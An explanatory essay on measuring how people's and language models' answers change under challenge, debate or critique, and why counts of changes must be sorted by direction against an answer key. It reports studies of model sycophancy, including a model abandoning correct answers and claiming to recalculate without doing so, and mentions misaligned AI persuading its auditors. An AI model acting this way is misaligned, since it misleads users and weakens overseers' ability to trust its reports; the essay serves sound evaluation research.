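# Counting belief changes versus scoring whether belief changes were improvements

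## What a belief change can and cannot show

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and how those people can check that they do. Many of its experiments follow the same plan. A researcher asks a person or a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) a question, presents an argument, challenge, debate or critique, and then asks the question again. If the answer changes, the researcher records a belief change. Finding out whether the second answer was better usually takes a separate measurement.

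Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Someone then challenges every answer, and each system changes 20 of them. The first changes 15 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so it finishes with 60 + 15 − 5 = 70 right. The second does the reverse and finishes with 50. Both have a change rate of 20%, which is the share of all cases in which the stated answer after an intervention differs from the one before. Many papers call this the flip rate; *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), for example, defines it as the fraction of trials on which a model revises. A reader who knows only this rate cannot tell the system that gained ten points from the one that lost ten. The rate does limit the final score, but only to a wide range, since 20 changes from a start of 60 can leave anywhere from 40 to 80 right.

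A change is helpful if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and harmful if it does the reverse. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs an answer key, which is a set of known correct answers. When a question has more than two options, a system can also change from one wrong answer to another, which raises the change rate without affecting accuracy. Accuracy alone can also mislead. A third system that made ten helpful and ten harmful changes would still score 60, and anyone who compared only the scores before and after would conclude that the challenges had no effect.

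Examiners have sorted changes this way for decades, because students widely believe that changing an answer lowers their score. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* cites a 2005 analysis of medical examinations in which 55% of changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 20% from one wrong answer to another. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) looked at 27,830 candidates for a medical licence in the United States. About 68% changed at least one answer, and of those, about 45% raised their score by doing so and about 28% lowered it. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) attributes the belief's survival partly to people reproaching themselves more for abandoning a right answer than for sticking with a wrong one. These figures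 don't show how a model behaves when challenged, because exam candidates choose which answers to revisit and nobody argues with them. But a count of changed answers alone could not have shown students that their belief was wrong.

### Three questions about a change

Readers of a before-and-after study can ask whether the belief changed, whether it moved closer to the truth, and whether the evidence presented justified the change. The answers can differ within a single case.

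On Friday evening Maria thinks there is a 30% chance of rain at Saturday's picnic, based only on the season. She then looks up a forecast of 70%, from a service whose 70% forecasts come true about seven times in ten, and tells her friends she is 95% sure it will rain. Saturday is dry. Her belief moved 65 points, away from the truth. The forecast supported moving to about 70%, but nothing supported the last 25 points. If it had rained, her belief would have moved towards the truth, but the size of the change and how far the evidence justified it would have been the same.

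A belief change is warranted if the information the person or model had at the time justified it, whether or not the new belief turns out to be correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply this standard to language models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

Experimenters often build tests in which a belief change is either both correct and justified or neither. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of answer flip. In "unsupported-yielding", a model abandons a right answer after a user objects without offering anything new. In "rational-updating", a model replaces a wrong answer with the right one after the user supplies relevant evidence. Separating the two is clearly better than adding them together in a plain change rate,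 but this distinction leaves out two other cases. A model may abandon a right answer because of credible but misleading evidence, or it may correct a wrong answer only because someone objected. The second case is easy to produce by accident. On two-option questions, a model that switches its answer after every objection will correct all of its mistakes, and a scorer who looks only at the initially wrong answers will give it full marks.

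### What "belief" means for a language model

For these experiments, a belief is the answer, or the degree of confidence in a claim, that a person or model states when asked. This definition takes no position on what goes on inside the model. It also leaves open whether a stated answer is stable enough to be worth measuring, or whether a slightly different prompt would have changed it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by treating a belief as a tool for predicting a model's responses. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they gave each model 16 different requests, including requests for a probability, a decision, or a bet at stated odds. They checked whether a single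 number per case, inferred from some of the responses, would predict the others. For the most capable models it predicted them well, and one plain request for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance they got by pooling responses. For weaker models the stated probability was a much poorer summary, and the decisions themselves were less consistent with one another. So the same change in a stated answer is better evidence about a strong model's later behaviour than about a weak one's.

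*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs depend on context far more than people's or animals' do, and that a model readily treats the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a changed answer might be a change of role. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' stated beliefs vary even when nobody is arguing. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each stretch of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation within a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had produced.

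### Why alignment researchers measure it

Persuasion is one reason, because a system that can change people's minds could be used for fraud or propaganda, and could also use that skill on its own supervisors. One danger that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) identify in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is that AI systems with misaligned objectives might sway the people who audit them.

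Other researchers want beliefs to change. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded judges' answers before and after such debates. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general view of the topic, so that answers could change in either direction. Critique serves the same purpose as debate, but a single model or person points out faults in an answer and the overseer reconsiders it.

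Sycophancy, following Shapira and colleagues, is a model's tendency to give a user's stated view more weight than the evidence for it deserves. Not all researchers use this definition. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the term applied to anything from endorsing a user's false claim to praising the user too much. If sycophancy means excess weight, a changed answer is not enough to show it, and the researcher still has to show that the user's remark deserved less weight than the model gave it.

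Developers want models to be able to self-correct, which means reviewing, criticising and revising their own answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) focuses on revision without tools, hints or human feedback, because only an improvement made without such help shows that the model can find its own mistakes.

Never changing an answer makes a judge useless in a debate but would let a model pass many tests for sycophancy. A finding that 20% of answers changed could therefore be good news to one research group and a warning to another, and each group would need to know which answers changed to tell which it was.

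### The case for counting

Researchers still have good reason to report a bare count of belief changes, because a count needs no answer key and much of what people discuss with chatbots has none. Ye and colleagues point out that the early definitions of sycophancy relied on a ground truth and could not be applied where none exists. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by rating a model's manner towards the user instead of scoring correctness.

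In a test of moral judgment, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models 240 short first-person stories and asked whether what the narrator did was wrong. The stories came with consensus labels, but Huang and Zhang declined to treat them as truth. They instead measured how far a user's remark moved the verdict compared with the same exchange without the remark. That seems the right choice, because scoring the verdicts would have rewarded models for agreeing with the people who wrote the labels. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, which had correct answers, they sorted the changes by direction, objecting that the ordinary flip rate "counts a correction and a capitulation alike".

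Many sycophancy tests do score whether a change was an improvement. Huang and Zhang compared fourteen earlier tests and classified nine as scoring changes against a reference answer, one as partly doing so, and four as not doing so. Two of those four dealt with users' opinions or with uncertain judgments, where it is hard to say what the reference answer would be.

Influence can also matter in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, asked 10,101 people for a position between 0 and 100 on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Most of them then talked with a model that argued for one side, and the rest read information cards. A participant who began on the other side and crossed 50 counted as a "flip", and one who moved further in the direction they already leaned counted as a "strengthening". The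 supplements and investment funds were invented, so there was no fact about which one a participant ought to prefer. In experiments of this kind, the researcher decides which side the model argues, so scoring the results for truth would mostly measure that decision. Counting the changes measures how much power the model has to move people, and whoever controls the model can use that power for either side.

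Akbulut and colleagues also separate two ways in which manipulation does harm. The process harms people by bypassing their ability to reason, even when it fails to convince them. The outcome harms them when they change a belief or action in a way that goes against their interests. A count of belief changes covers part of the second harm, but it doesn't measure whether the change hurt the person or how the model caused it. The researchers called their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant might have changed their mind in response to a sound argument.

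Researchers can sometimes check the arguments used to change people's minds, even when the question has no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion on 707 political issues and also checked the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is worrying whatever one's view of the political issues.

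A count of changed opinions is incomplete even as a measure of influence, because it misses changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour are correlated. If someone who already supports a cause signs a petition after talking to a chatbot, their opinion hasn't changed, and a study that recorded only opinions would show no effect from that conversation.

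## Recording a change that the intervention caused

Suppose a model changes 12 of its 100 answers after someone challenges them, and 9 when someone merely asks the questions again. The challenge raised the change rate by 3 percentage points, not 12. To isolate this effect, the researcher runs a matched control, which repeats the measurement without the argument or challenge and keeps everything else the same, then subtracts the control's change rate.

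A model's answer can change when it is asked again, for two reasons. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can give different answers. The second request also comes in a longer conversation, and small differences in wording can change the answer of a model that was nearly undecided. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured both effects together. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer and a piece of advice both blanked out. The model changed some answers although it had learned nothing new, more often where it had been less confident. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, removed the randomness by making models always pick the most likely word. Qwen2.5-7B, a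 small open model, still switched between right and wrong on 16 of 200 trivia questions when the user wrote only "Again, briefly."

### Eliciting the first answer

The researcher has to decide whether the model will see its first answer when it gives its second. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when they hid the first answer and in 13.1% when they showed it, averaged over all kinds of advice. When they showed the answer and gave no advice, Gemma never changed it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias, with models expressing up to 26% higher confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Showing the answer matches an ordinary conversation, while hiding it gives a better idea of how settled the judgment was. Either method works if the control uses it too. People remember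 what they said, so a study of people can't hide the first answer and usually needs a separate group who answer twice without hearing the argument.

A model's first answer may also be one it rarely gives. Huang and Zhang asked each of their moral questions 21 times before challenging the model, and normally started from a majority answer. When they started from a rarer answer, nine of ten models shifted back to their usual verdict under an opposing opinion, by 33 to 77 points more than in the control, almost regardless of what the user said. A researcher who asks only once will start some cases from these rarer answers, and the return to the usual verdict will look like an effect of the challenge.

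Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to avoid wavering by keeping only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. This is a weak safeguard because they tested six other models, and in Huang and Zhang's data, the questions that one model answered inconsistently overlapped only weakly with those that another did.

### Choosing what goes in between

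A challenge often contains both a claim that the model is wrong and an alternative answer. Tran separated the two by sending Qwen2.5-7B different second messages after identical first turns. The counts are out of 200 questions.

| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again ("Again, briefly") | 4 | 12 |
| Asks again and discourages changing | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 12 | 71 |
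| Says the answer is wrong, offers the right one | 65 | 15 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers another wrong one | 0 | 30 |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |

An objection with no alternative produced 83 of these changes and an objection with the right answer produced 80, so a count would make the two messages look about equally powerful. But the model ended with 30% of its answers right after the first and 84.5% after the second. It hardly ever corrected a mistake unless the user gave it the right answer. At least 80% of the 15 losses recorded after the user gave the right answer came from the software that matched answers to the key.

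Researchers can vary two features of an intervention at once without noticing. SycEval, a sycophancy test, compared objections that came before the model's answer with objections that came after it, and its designers attributed the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the milder early objections named an answer while the milder late ones did not, so they wrote a late version that did. Naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations of model and task.

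### Eliciting the second answer

A model can say it rejects an argument and still answer differently the next time someone asks the question. Huang and colleagues therefore measured belief changes by asking a separate yes-or-no question after each of four persuasive messages, rather than by looking at the model's replies to those messages. They took the answer from the probabilities the model gave to its first word, and they left these questions and answers out of the conversation. Otherwise, the model would have read each measurement before the next one.

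A yes-or-no answer misses any loss of confidence that doesn't reverse the answer, as they acknowledge. They also counted only changes from right to wrong and divided by all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start, so a model that began with every answer wrong would score as perfectly robust. The condition they call a baseline already contains persuasive appeals, so it cannot show how often answers would have changed without any.

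Asking a model for more detail, such as a confidence score, can change its answers. When Huang and colleagues had models give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether posts were hateful, the share of questions on which it kept its answer under ordinary persuasion fell from 61% to 5%. But Mistral 7B became more resistant on general knowledge questions. A researcher who asks for confidence on only one side of a comparison could mistake the effect of asking for the effect of the argument.

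Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared three ways of measuring a belief. They had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions. Before and after the debate, they asked each model to choose between two opposing statements, to rate its agreement from 0 to 100, and to speak or act in a practical version of the case. Another model judged which side the action reflected. GPT-5 changed its chosen statement in 54.7% of cases, its rating moved 29.2 points on average, and its behaviour changed in 40.6% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 24.9%, 19.1 points and 40.0%. GPT-5 therefore changed its chosen statement more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but changed its behaviour about as often.

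Each of these measures has its own blind spot:

- **Forced choice.** A model that slides from 95% to 55% in favour of a statement still picks it, while one that slips from 51% to 49% counts as a change. The choice also left out the neutral position that the rating scale included.
- **Agreement scale.** Geng and colleagues scored movement away from the model's original side as positive. If a model's ratings wander across the midpoint at random, that formula gives a positive average even when nothing has influenced it.
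- **Observed behaviour.** Someone has to infer a belief from an action that may have another explanation. In one of their examples, a model working as a border officer refused an applicant whose documents were missing, and the judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. The officer may only have been following the existing rules.

The researchers measure a shift by comparing the answers before and after the intervention, without subtracting the changes that re-asking alone would produce. On a separate set of political questions, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its chosen statements after researching a book or document, so its answers there can't have been very unstable. This is weak evidence that answers were stable in the debates, which used different questions, including safety requests that the researchers selected because one model accepted them and another refused.

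Measures of confidence can disagree too. A researcher can ask a model how sure it is, or calculate the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Kumaran (2026) concluded in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the two measures are not interchangeable. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability of its answer's wording rose by 0.14.

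Even an instruction about format can change the result. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave way 19 percentage points more often and another 8 points less often. They also sampled the answer after the objection 20 times per question. If a model gives way one time in five, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, so a test that uses only the most likely reply will show it never giving way.

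### Choosing what to subtract

Huang and Zhang built their method, SycoLens, around a control that is easy to describe. Each test conversation contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. The control deletes the user's line and keeps every other character. For each question they take the share of second answers that differ from the first, subtract the same share in the control, and then average over questions:

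effect = average of (change rate with the line − change rate without it)

In one story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times. When asked again without any comment from the user, it still answered "acceptable", but it answered "wrong" when the user added, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong".

The subtraction matters more for some models than for others. On the longest arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control, while Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed about 1% or less. A raw change rate would have included all of Haiku's instability in the user's measured effect.

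The control conversation is one sentence shorter, so the difference also includes the effect of adding any sentence at all. That effect seems small. Insulting the model or its answer moved moral verdicts by 2 to 3 points on average, compared with 12 or 13 for an opposing opinion.

Other researchers compare a leading remark with a neutral one, so the result depends on how the neutral one is worded. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "right?" to a stated preference lowered agreement by 7.1 points compared with asking "Is Luna the better choice?" The drop was 1.4 points when the user named both options first, and 17.0 points when the user asked whether to go with Luna and the leading version changed to match. The three neutral questions drew agreement 48%, 31% and 71% of the time, respectively, and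 agreement with the leading remark varied in the same direction but by less. Although the size of the effect depended heavily on the neutral question, the models kept roughly the same order.

Researchers disagree about which remarks are neutral. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) treats "Are you sure?" as neutral pressure and reports that it changed 4–11% of answers. Huang and Zhang count the same words as a challenge.

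### What SycoLens found

Huang and Zhang ran 762,018 of these controlled conversations on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They varied the user's line, the answer already in the conversation, the format of the reply and the type of question to see how much a model's score depended on each.

The user's lines fell into two main groups. Opinions stated the opposite verdict ("I'm certain this was wrong"), while disputes challenged the answer without stating one ("I don't think your answer is right"). Within each group, the models ranked in much the same order from line to line, with average rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.88 (1 means an identical order). Between the groups the average correlation was −0.01, so how readily a model gave way to an opinion barely predicted how readily it gave way to a dispute. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points under a fairly confident opinion and 5 under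 a mild dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the most under the dispute, by 22 points, but moved 13 under the opinion. The split appeared again with 80 new stories and reworded lines.

This result is surprising because the stories allowed only two verdicts, so telling a model that "acceptable" is not right implies that the verdict should be "wrong". Huang and Zhang did not isolate the cause, since their opinion lines differed from their dispute lines in other ways besides naming a verdict. Whatever the cause, a sycophancy score based on one kind of line is a poor guide to how a model responds to the other.

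Claude Opus 5 did not change its answer under either of the two lines that were compared most closely, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer twice in 24,000 conversations that started from its own first answers. Neither model was part of the main arithmetic test, so these figures don't show whether they would keep a wrong answer as consistently.

The effect was much larger on questions where a model's answers were divided. A fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where at least 4 of a model's 21 answers disagreed with the majority than on questions where all 21 agreed. For the mild dispute, the difference was about 37 points. Sonnet 5 moved 92 points on its ten most divided questions and 25.5 on average. Part of this pattern is reasonable, since someone who is nearly undecided should need less to change their mind. But unanimous questions, which made up most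 of the test, contributed about half the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

The mix of questions can therefore determine the headline figure. If a challenge changes 10% of a model's settled answers and 50% of its divided ones, the figure will be 14% on a test with one divided question in ten and 30% on a test with equal numbers of each.

The reply format also changed the rankings. The correlation between opinions and disputes was −0.01 when models replied freely and ended with a verdict. It rose to 0.65 when they had to answer yes or no, and to 0.47 when they chose between lettered options, though with ten models the 0.47 could be chance. These restricted formats weakened the effect of disputes more than the effect of opinions. Haiku's 22-point movement under the mild dispute shrank to 4 points when it answered yes or no.

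Some of the yes-or-no result came from a bias towards the word "no". Huang and Zhang detected it by asking both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of these questions, but under pressure models often gave more "no" answers than consistency allows. When the researchers used only the phrasing in which a changed verdict required a "yes", the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.34.

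#### Moving towards or away from the truth

In the arithmetic problems, a short program repeatedly updates two counters, and the model has to determine whether one counter ends above or below a given number. The test covered six models.

Comparing how often wrong and right answers change would be somewhat biased, because models drift back to their usual answers. If a model usually gets a problem right, its wrong answers are rare and tend to revert, which can be mistaken for a general tendency to correct errors. If it usually gets the problem wrong, its right answers tend to revert to wrong ones. Huang and Zhang designed the "truth effect" to cancel out this bias. For each problem, they subtract the effect of pressure on right answers from its effect on wrong answers. They average these differences separately for problems the model usually gets right and problems it usually gets wrong, then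 take the midpoint of the two averages. A positive result means that pressure dislodges wrong answers more than right ones. The method assumes that the tendency to revert is equally strong in both sets of problems.

When the user gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fairly confident opinion, the two averages were +60.7 and +41.4, so the truth effect was about +51 points. Under the mild dispute, it was +65. The model appeared to treat the user's line as a request to check its work. Its replies showed fresh calculation 15% of the time without pressure, compared with 70–91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. Of those recalculated replies, 85–94% ended on the correct side.

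Haiku 4.5 did the opposite when the user gave the same opinion, abandoning right answers more readily than wrong ones. Its averages were −26.3 and −6.8, a truth effect of about −16.5. It switched to the user's side in 98% of the replies that showed no working. In one conversation, it had correctly said that a counter ended below 93.5. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate carefully, showed no calculation, and said the counter was 94. The true value was 87. But its truth effect was +17.5 when the user only asked "Are you sure?", so the sign of the effect depended on the wording.

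Written reasoning can make a model less likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a correct answer with its full calculation already in the conversation, pressure raised the change rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the conversation contained just the result and verdict. A calculation with a deliberate mistake reduced corrections of the wrong conclusion by 29 and 41 points under two kinds of dispute. On new programs, the benefit of the correct calculation was too uncertain to confirm for this model, but the faulty calculation again reduced corrections.

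### What a reported change rate must state

- The exact words that came between the two answers, and whether they named an answer.
- Where the first answer came from, how many times the researcher sampled it, and whether it stayed in view.
- How the researcher obtained the second answer, including its format and the number of samples.
- The change rate in the matched control, and exactly what the control left out.
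- How many questions had divided first answers, with the change rate for those and for the settled ones.
- How many changes went towards the right answer and how many away from it, wherever an answer key exists.

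## Sorting changes by direction when the answers are known

With an answer key, a researcher can sort questions by whether the first answer was right and whether the second was. The table below does this for an imaginary model that answers two sets of 100 yes-or-no questions, then answers each question again after a challenge. Its first answers are right on 80 of the easier questions and 50 of the harder ones. In both sets, it abandons 10% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones.

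| First answer | Second answer | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong (harmful change) | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right (helpful change) | 6 | 15 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 14 | 35 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

On the easier set, 14 answers change and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. On the harder set, 20 answers change and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The model responds to challenges in the same way both times. Accuracy moves in different directions because the model starts with more right answers to lose on the easier set and more wrong ones to fix on the harder set.

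The last row is empty because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) counts changes from one wrong answer to another separately, but many papers merge them with repeated mistakes. Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 models revising their own answers, is one of the papers that merge them. On 1,319 school-level maths problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B made 381 helpful changes and 44 harmful ones, and was wrong both times on 708 problems. Its change rate was 32% if it repeated all 708 mistakes, and 86% if it replaced every one with a new mistake. Its accuracy is the same in either case, but a model that keeps giving the same wrong number has a settled view, while one that gives a new wrong number each time is probably guessing.

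### The break-even point

Three quantities determine what happens to accuracy. The initial accuracy, *a*, is the share of first answers that were right. The loss rate, *c*, is the share of those right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. The correction rate, *w*, is the share of the initially wrong answers that it changed to the right one. As shares of all cases, harmful changes are *ac* and helpful changes are (1 − *a*)*w*, so:

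net accuracy change = (1 − a)w − ac

For the easier set this is 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.02, a fall of 2 points. For the harder set it is 0.50 × 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.10 = +0.10, a rise of 10. The formula is bookkeeping and makes no assumption about how models behave. Setting it to zero gives the break-even condition:

w/c = a/(1 − a)

At 80% accuracy, a model has four right answers for every wrong one, so its correction rate must be four times its loss rate to keep accuracy level. The imaginary model's correction rate is only three times its loss rate, so its accuracy falls. At 50% accuracy, it would only need to correct wrong answers at the same rate as it abandons right ones.

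Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and points out that the required ratio rises steeply with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and abandons more than one in 19 of its right answers ends up less accurate even if it corrects every mistake. Strong models therefore face a high required ratio on any test they have nearly mastered.

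A correction rate above the loss rate may therefore look like an improvement even when accuracy has fallen. Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading solutions written by another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but abandoned 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers (80%) and abandoned 10 of its 173 right ones (6%), and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Starting accuracy explains only part of the difference between these results, because both rates also changed with the swap.

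### Confidence Level and Critique Score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, split self-correction into the same two parts. Their Confidence Level is the probability that a model's answer is right after revision, given that it was right before, which is 1 − *c*. Their Critique Score is the probability that the revised answer is right, given that the first was wrong, which is *w*. They then write:

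accuracy after = a × Confidence Level + (1 − a) × Critique Score

For the easier set, 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78, as before. Despite its name, the Confidence Level does not measure how sure a model says it is. Yang and colleagues estimated both quantities from the probabilities a model gave to each option, or from repeated samples, so their figures are expected rates rather than counts from a single run.

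Their results show that accuracy can fall even when a model corrects many of its wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest Critique Score of eleven models, correcting 52.9% of its wrong answers. But it kept only 81.7% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. Its correction rate was 2.9 times its loss rate, but keeping accuracy at 85.0% required a ratio of 5.7.

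To rank models by a single number, Yang and colleagues proposed a Relative Self-Correction Score. It locates the final accuracy between the lowest and highest values they thought plausible for a given start:

score = (accuracy after − a²) / (2a − 2a²)

The score is meant to remove the influence of initial accuracy, but it doesn't. The imaginary model gets 0.44 on the easier set and 0.70 on the harder one, even though its loss and correction rates are the same on both. The plausible range also depends on the assumption that a model's Confidence Level is never below its initial accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo broke that assumption on CommonsenseQA, where its Confidence Level was 81.7% and its initial accuracy was 85.0%. Reporting the loss rate and the correction rate separately avoids both problems.

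### What happens over repeated rounds

If someone challenges the imaginary model again and again, and its two rates never change, its accuracy after each round is *w* + (1 − *w* − *c*) times its accuracy before it. These are the results, in per cent:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier set | 80 | 78 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Harder set | 50 | 60 | 66 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 73.1 |

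Both rows approach an accuracy of *w*/(*w* + *c*) = 0.30/0.40 = 75%. At that level, the model loses 7.5 right answers per hundred questions each round and gains 7.5, so accuracy stays the same. The model still changes 15% of its answers every round, so someone who tracked only the change rate couldn't tell that the challenges had stopped affecting accuracy.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this reasoning into a theory of repeated self-correction. Its formula for the limit, Critique Score / (1 − Confidence Level + Critique Score), is again *w*/(*w* + *c*). Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor, Confidence Level − Critique Score, which is 0.6 in the example. The paper calls the limit an upper bound, although a model that starts above it falls towards it.

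Their earlier figures for Llama3-8B show how this can happen. The model started at 71.0% accuracy on school maths problems. Repeating the question gave a Confidence Level of 91.7% and a Critique Score of 44.9%, which implies an accuracy limit of 84%. Asking "Are you sure?" and telling the model to reconsider gave 77.7% and 47.9%, which implies a limit of 68%, below its starting accuracy. In the 2025 paper, the same model's accuracy did fall over successive rounds of "Are you sure?".

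#### Are the rates really constant?

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely followed the actual ones across eight models and eight question sets, though not every combination was tested. This is good evidence that the formula can forecast accuracy over a few rounds. The evidence that the rates stay constant is weaker, because they plotted the rates round by round for only one model, Llama3-8B, and described them as nearly constant.

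The theory's equations give a reason to expect some drift. They give each question its own loss and correction rates, which stay fixed because the model sees only its latest answer. The loss rate for the whole set is an average over the questions the model currently has right. As the model loses fragile right answers, that average can change even though each question's rates don't.

Statisticians have met this problem in studies of how people move between jobs or other states. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) states that it is often unrealistic to assume everyone is equally likely to move, and builds on a 1955 model that separates people who may move from people who never do. The same split could produce the results for the easier set. Suppose the model never changes its answers on 72 questions, 64 of which it has right. On the other 28, it starts with 16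 right, and in each round it switches half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. In the first round it loses 8 right answers and gains 6, as in the table. It then has 14 right and 14 wrong among the 28, so in every later round it loses 7 and gains 7, and its overall accuracy stays at 78% instead of falling toward 75%.

In this version the loss rate falls from 10% to 9.0% after the first round and the correction rate rises from 30% to 31.8%. Both would look nearly constant on a graph, and most readers would dismiss the drift as noise, but it can cause a 3-point error in the predicted limit.

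Yang and colleagues also planted first answers so that Llama3-8B began with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% right, and it reached the same final accuracy each time. This is evidence against there being many questions on which the model never changes its answer. It doesn't show that the model changes its answers at the same rates on every question, because even if the rates differed, accuracy on each question would settle at its own limit regardless of the first answer.

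The theory also assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally easy to correct. This must be true with two options, since only one is wrong, but with more options some mistakes may be much harder to correct than others. Earlier answers and challenges also stay in view in an ordinary conversation, so a model might become more or less likely to change its answer as they accumulate. Reitich tested whether knowing only if an answer is right or wrong is enough to predict the result of the next step. The test used two different steps in a row. Mistral re-solved problems with Llama's help, then a third model checked the result. Multiplying the two steps' rates together gave transition probabilities that were off by 2 to 6 percentage points on average, and by 13 at worst.

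Yang and colleagues write that their theory nearly rules out self-correction without outside feedback, because accuracy cannot exceed the limit. That seems too strong. The limit depends on the model, prompt and set of questions, and for Llama3-8B, changing the prompt alone moved it by 16 points.

Comparing only the first and last answers from several rounds also misses reversals in between. In a test of *BiVerify* (2026), a method for correcting mathematical answers, 288 initially wrong answers became right at some stage, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Another 16 answers started right, went wrong and recovered. A first-to-last table would list all 43 as unchanged. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that works through each question in eight loops, and 10.1% of its answers switched between right and wrong more than once.

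### Auditing a published result

Papers often report a change rate and the accuracy before and after, but not the table. For two-option questions, a reader can reconstruct it. Let *f* be the change rate and *D* the net accuracy change. Every change is either helpful or harmful, so *f* is their sum and *D* is helpful minus harmful. Solving for each gives:

harmful changes = (f − D)/2

helpful changes = (f + D)/2

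With *f* = 14% and *D* = −2 points, harmful changes made up 8% of all cases and helpful changes made up 6%. Dividing the harmful changes by the 80% of cases that were right at first recovers the loss rate of 10%, and dividing the helpful changes by the 20% that were wrong recovers the correction rate of 30%.

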